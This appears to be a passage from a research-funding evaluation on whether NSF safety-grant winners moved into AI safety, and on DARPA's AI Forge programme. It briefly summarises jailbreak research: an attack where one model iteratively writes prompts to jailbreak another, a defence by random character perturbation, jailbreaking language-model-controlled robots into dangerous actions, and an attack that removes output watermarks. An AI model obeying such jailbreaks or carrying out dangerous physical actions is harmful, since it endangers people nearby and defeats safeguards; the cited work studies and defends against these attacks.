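Li's SLES project was about recognising inputs unlike those a system normally receives. She has since applied a similar idea to language models. In *HaloScope* (2024), Du, Xiao and Li tried to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Labelling thousands of answers as true or false is expensive, so their method starts with the unlabelled answers a model produces in normal use. It uses patterns in the model's internal activity to separate probable hallucinations from the rest, then trains a classifier on these provisional labels.

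This is close to her project's original problem, which was also to find unusual cases in a stream of unlabelled data. Her methods transferred to a general-purpose model, as the more optimistic commenter in 2023 had expected such research to do.

SLES probably did not cause her move to language models, though. A language model writes by choosing one small piece of text at a time, and the alignment method in Khanov, Burapacheep and Li's *ARGS* (2024) uses a second model, trained to predict what people prefer, to influence each choice. The submission deadline for the conference where they presented the paper was in September 2023, a month before NSF announced the awards. Li may have known about her grant by then, and the money may have helped her do more of this work, but she had already started.

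#### The Harvard project

Harvard's project was about general-purpose AI from the beginning, so its researchers did not have to change direction to work on it. NSF did not name them in its announcement. The only Harvard participant at the 2025 workshop was Hanlin Zhang, who may have worked on the project.

In November 2023 Zhang and colleagues, including the Harvard professor Boaz Barak, released *Watermarks in the Sand*. A watermark is a hidden signal that marks a model's output as AI-generated. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark. The attacker must be able to judge the quality of an output and make small random changes that usually preserve it. After enough changes, the watermark is gone and the output is of similar quality.

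The paper fits the project's aim of finding theoretical assurances for generative AI, although its result is that one kind is impossible. It appeared a week after NSF's announcement, so the grant could have paid for little or none of the work.

Barak joined OpenAI in 2024 and has worked on safety there. If he was one of the SLES investigators, he would still be working on AI safety after the grant, but a count of lasting entrants based only on university grants would miss him.

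#### Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at Pennsylvania

Matni and Pappas proposed to make robots safer by connecting two stages of the robots' development. Mallon explains that the researchers first train a robot to deal with problems they can predict. When the robot meets something unexpected in use, it has to balance its own safety against the chance to collect useful data for the next round of training. A walking robot that slips on a patch of oil, for example, learns more than one that stays on flat ground. The researchers planned to test their methods on a walking robot in a search-and-rescue scenario.

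In October 2023, before NSF's announcement, Pappas and his colleagues released two papers on jailbreaking language models. Chao and colleagues' *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) describes an attack in which one language model writes prompts to jailbreak another and improves them after each failure. Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas's *SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random and combines the model's responses. Many jailbreaks depend on exact wording, so the changes often stop them.

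A year later, Robey and colleagues combined the two subjects in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024). They showed that an attacker could use prompts to make robots controlled by language models, including a commercial robot dog, carry out dangerous actions.

Pappas is the best example among the winners of an established engineer who moved into the safety of general-purpose AI. But he began before the award was public, and he worked on a subject that SLES largely excluded. Counting winners with papers on language models would therefore credit SLES with work it would probably have refused to fund.

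#### Dinesh Jayaraman at Pennsylvania

Jayaraman contributed to the other Pennsylvania project, on reinforcement learning with precise safety guarantees. Since applying, he has worked with language models mainly as tools for training robots.

In reinforcement learning, a researcher has to write a reward function, a formula that gives the system points for doing what the researcher wants, and good ones are hard to write. *Eureka* (2023), by Ma, Jayaraman and colleagues, showed that a language model could write reward functions as code, test them and improve them. Their *DrEureka* (2024) used a similar method to transfer skills from a simulator to real robots, including a four-legged robot that balanced on a yoga ball. The researchers gave the language model safety instructions so that the robot would not learn movements that worked in simulation but were dangerous in the real world.

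This counts as a move towards general-purpose models, but much less clearly as a move into AI safety in the narrow sense, because the main achievement is getting robots to learn difficult skills with less human effort. The grant is also unlikely to have prompted *Eureka*, because the paper appeared in October 2023.

#### Nebraska and Augusta

The fifth project seems to have kept its original focus. The abstract on FindGrants lists autonomous vehicles, robots and industrial automation as uses for its methods, but doesn't mention language models. Dung Tran of Nebraska and Weiming Xiang of Augusta attended the 2025 workshop, where they would have met people working on chatbots and AI agents. The project can still make autonomous vehicles safer without taking up those subjects.

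### How many moved, and how many would have moved anyway?

At least 5 of the 11 projects from 2023 either study general-purpose models or include a known investigator who has published on them. Two of these, the Harvard project and the one at UCLA and Illinois, were about generative AI when NSF chose them. The other nine projects did not start with generative AI, but at least three of them, Li's and the two at Pennsylvania, had someone who worked on it. Two of those three involved research on the safety of the models themselves.

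These counts are minimums, because most of the projects have several investigators, not all of them publicly named, and others may have written about language models too. The counts also reflect people's interests rather than what the grants funded. A professor usually has several sources of money, so a winner's paper may have nothing to do with SLES.

Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because so many computer scientists turned to language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If a third of similar professors without SLES grants did the same, three of nine would match what we would expect from grants that had no effect. If only a tenth did, three of nine would be stronger evidence of an effect, but with so few projects it could still easily be chance. Nobody seems to have measured what share of researchers in control, robotics and formal methods turned to language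 models.

Li, Pappas and Jayaraman had all worked on papers about language models by October 2023. SLES applicants had sent in their proposals that May, so writing a proposal may have drawn some of them towards the subject, as Mancuso and Broström think may have happened in Sweden. But the three professors' proposals were about unusual data and robots. A simpler explanation is that they became interested in language models at about the same time as everyone else.

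SLES could still have changed what kind of work the winners did on these models. Researchers who turn to language models can try to make them more capable, cheaper or safer, and a safety grant might make them more likely to choose safety. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare the share of the winners' papers that was about safety with the share for other professors who took up language models in 2023.

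### The programmes that closed

SLES had two deadlines. NSF now lists it as archived and seems not to have announced a third round or a direct successor. The winners can still apply to the agency's ordinary programmes. NSF says on its page *Super Intelligence* that it invests over $700 million a year in AI. This money may be the easiest to get for a control theorist who had NSF grants before SLES, but NSF has no particular reason to use its ordinary programmes to keep anyone working on safety.

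An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed NSF to use the term "super intelligence", and NSF's page now uses it for the AI research the agency has funded since the 1960s. If applicants copy the term, comparing texts to measure topics will make their work appear to have moved towards highly capable AI, even if they have only changed the label.

Britain's Alignment Project was another possible source of money, since it funded researchers in eight countries, including professors at American universities. The UK government had promised a second round for summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute no longer expects to run one this year and gave no reason. It does expect to offer other academic grants.

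The lack of a second round matters most to the Alignment Project's own winners. Some of its grants may last only six months, so a professor who began a short project in spring 2026 could have finished before autumn. That professor would then have had to find another funder or return to earlier work, so returning would be weak evidence that they didn't want to stay in AI safety.

The UK AI Security Institute has also run a smaller Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, for academics and non-profits in Britain and abroad. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on subjects such as cyberattacks, the misuse of AI and the protection of safeguards. Like the Alignment Project, it gives shortlisted applicants an expert to help them improve their proposals. The institute planned to decide on applications within about ten weeks, but it is unclear whether the fund is still taking them.

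### AI Forge

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced the new programme on 1 June 2026. The programme covers interpretability (making an AI system's behaviour understandable to people), control (keeping the system within limits that people set) and robustness against attackers. DARPA and NSF drew up a list of 15 research challenges after consulting AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

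These subjects are nearer to AI safety in the narrow sense than most of SLES was. According to NSF, the research on control should lay the groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". The second list of challenges, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, includes controlling AI systems that do research on their own and checking scientific results from systems that know more than human experts. (GovSignals is the company that runs the programme's online platform.)

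However, AI Forge has a different purpose from SLES. DARPA and NSF want it to help the armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies adopt AI sooner, and an NSF official said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. SLES rejected proposals that would increase safety mainly by improving ordinary performance. Some AI Forge research could make military systems both more controllable and more widely used, and people who care about severe risks from AI will disagree about whether that is progress.

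#### The terms

DARPA first described its plans in *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities. It expected to fund several projects a year at $750,000 to $3 million or more each. The first round instead capped each project at $1.5 million including overheads, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. The table compares the first round's terms with those of SLES.

| | SLES | AI Forge, first round |
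| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest award | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Maximum length | 4 years | 1 year |
| First document | Project description of up to 15 pages | Abstract of up to 5 pages |
| Proposals per university | No limit | 1 |
| Project leaders | No citizenship rule in the call's main terms | US citizens and permanent residents only |
| Selection | NSF, after review by outside experts | A governing council, after a presentation |
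| Research on attackers | Excluded | One of three main subjects |
| Outside partners | Two philanthropies | AI companies; no known philanthropy |

The largest SLES grant averaged $375,000 a year over four years. An AI Forge project lasts one year and could spend four times that amount, with computing provided on top of the spending limit. DARPA (2026) promises university researchers access to computing and models on the scale that leading AI companies use, which few professors could otherwise afford.

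But a one-year grant suits people who already work on the problem better than people who are thinking of entering it. A professor with a new idea would have to hire people, train them and produce results within 12 months, while a laboratory that already has experienced researchers can start at once. The grant also cannot fund a whole doctorate, so a student who joins a project may need money for another subject a year later.

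The principal investigator must spend at least 20% of their working time, about one day a week, on the project. This makes it harder to treat the grant as a small side project, but it does not guarantee a change of topic, because they might already have been spending that time on similar work.

The citizenship rule may exclude some good candidates. Foreign researchers, including those on ordinary work visas, can take part in a project but not lead it, and they need approval before the presentation stage. Universities must also agree to share the results, preferably under open-source licences, a condition most academics probably find attractive.

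#### Who can take part

Nearly 130 universities answered the request for information. This shows that many university administrations wanted a chance at the money, but not that 130 academics wanted to work on the control of AI. DARPA accepted one response of up to eight pages from each university and barred individual professors from sending their own. Responding did not commit anyone to do the research. DARPA called the responses evidence of "urgent, nationwide demand", which overstates what they show.

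The GovSignals site lists 129 participating institutions, including 12 of the 15 universities in NSF's 2023 announcement. Princeton, South Carolina and Augusta are missing, but 10 of the 11 projects have at least one university on the list. A university that isn't on the list can still join a project that another university leads.

The limit of one proposal per university could be a serious obstacle for the SLES winners. Pennsylvania alone has Matni, Pappas, Jayaraman and several other researchers who attended the 2025 workshop. They would have to compete for one place, or join a single team, before the government saw any of their ideas. The limit also keeps evaluators from seeing how many professors want to apply, since a university submits one proposal whether one professor is interested or 20 are.

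Several of the winners could make a plausible case for funding. Pappas's work on jailbreaks belongs under robustness. Li's research on detecting unusual data and false answers fits a challenge about predicting failures. A control engineer could apply to the "Enforce Authorized Bounds" challenge, which is about AI agents, by proposing to adapt methods that keep a robot within its limits. This would be a substantial change of subject if the engineer tested the methods on agents, but another case of relabelling if the project was about the same robots and only the wording of the abstract had changed.

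#### The first round

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge in June, and by late August GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* described the first cycle as closed. Universities send abstracts to Riverside Research, a non-profit that administers the programme. The governing council picks some of the teams to present their ideas, then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a contract with each winning team's university. Projects end with a demonstration to the council.

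GovSignals listed no active projects in late August, and no winners' names seem to be public, so it is unknown whether anyone from SLES applied or won. Universities that are turned down can submit a revised idea in a later round, and rounds are expected about every six months.

The challenges can change from one round to the next. The first list had 15 challenges in three areas, and the second has nine in four, because DARPA and NSF added an area on assurance and reorganised the others. This lets the programme keep up with AI, but a professor who starts a new line of research to suit one list cannot be sure the next one will include it.

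The programme's budget is unclear. A Department of War release, republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, lists $40 million beside the programme's name but does not say how many years this covers. If all of it went to projects at the first round's maximum, it would fund 26. That is more than SLES funded in its first round, but each would last a quarter as long as the longest SLES grants.

GovSignals lists only government bodies as sponsors of AI Forge. AI companies helped choose the research problems and will take part in the forum that guides the projects, but whether they will contribute money is unclear. No philanthropist is known to be involved, so AI Forge will not test whether a foundation can draw academics into AI safety by giving money through an agency. It could still help show why SLES winners continue or stop working on AI safety, because evaluators could compare winners who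 got AI Forge money with those who narrowly missed it.
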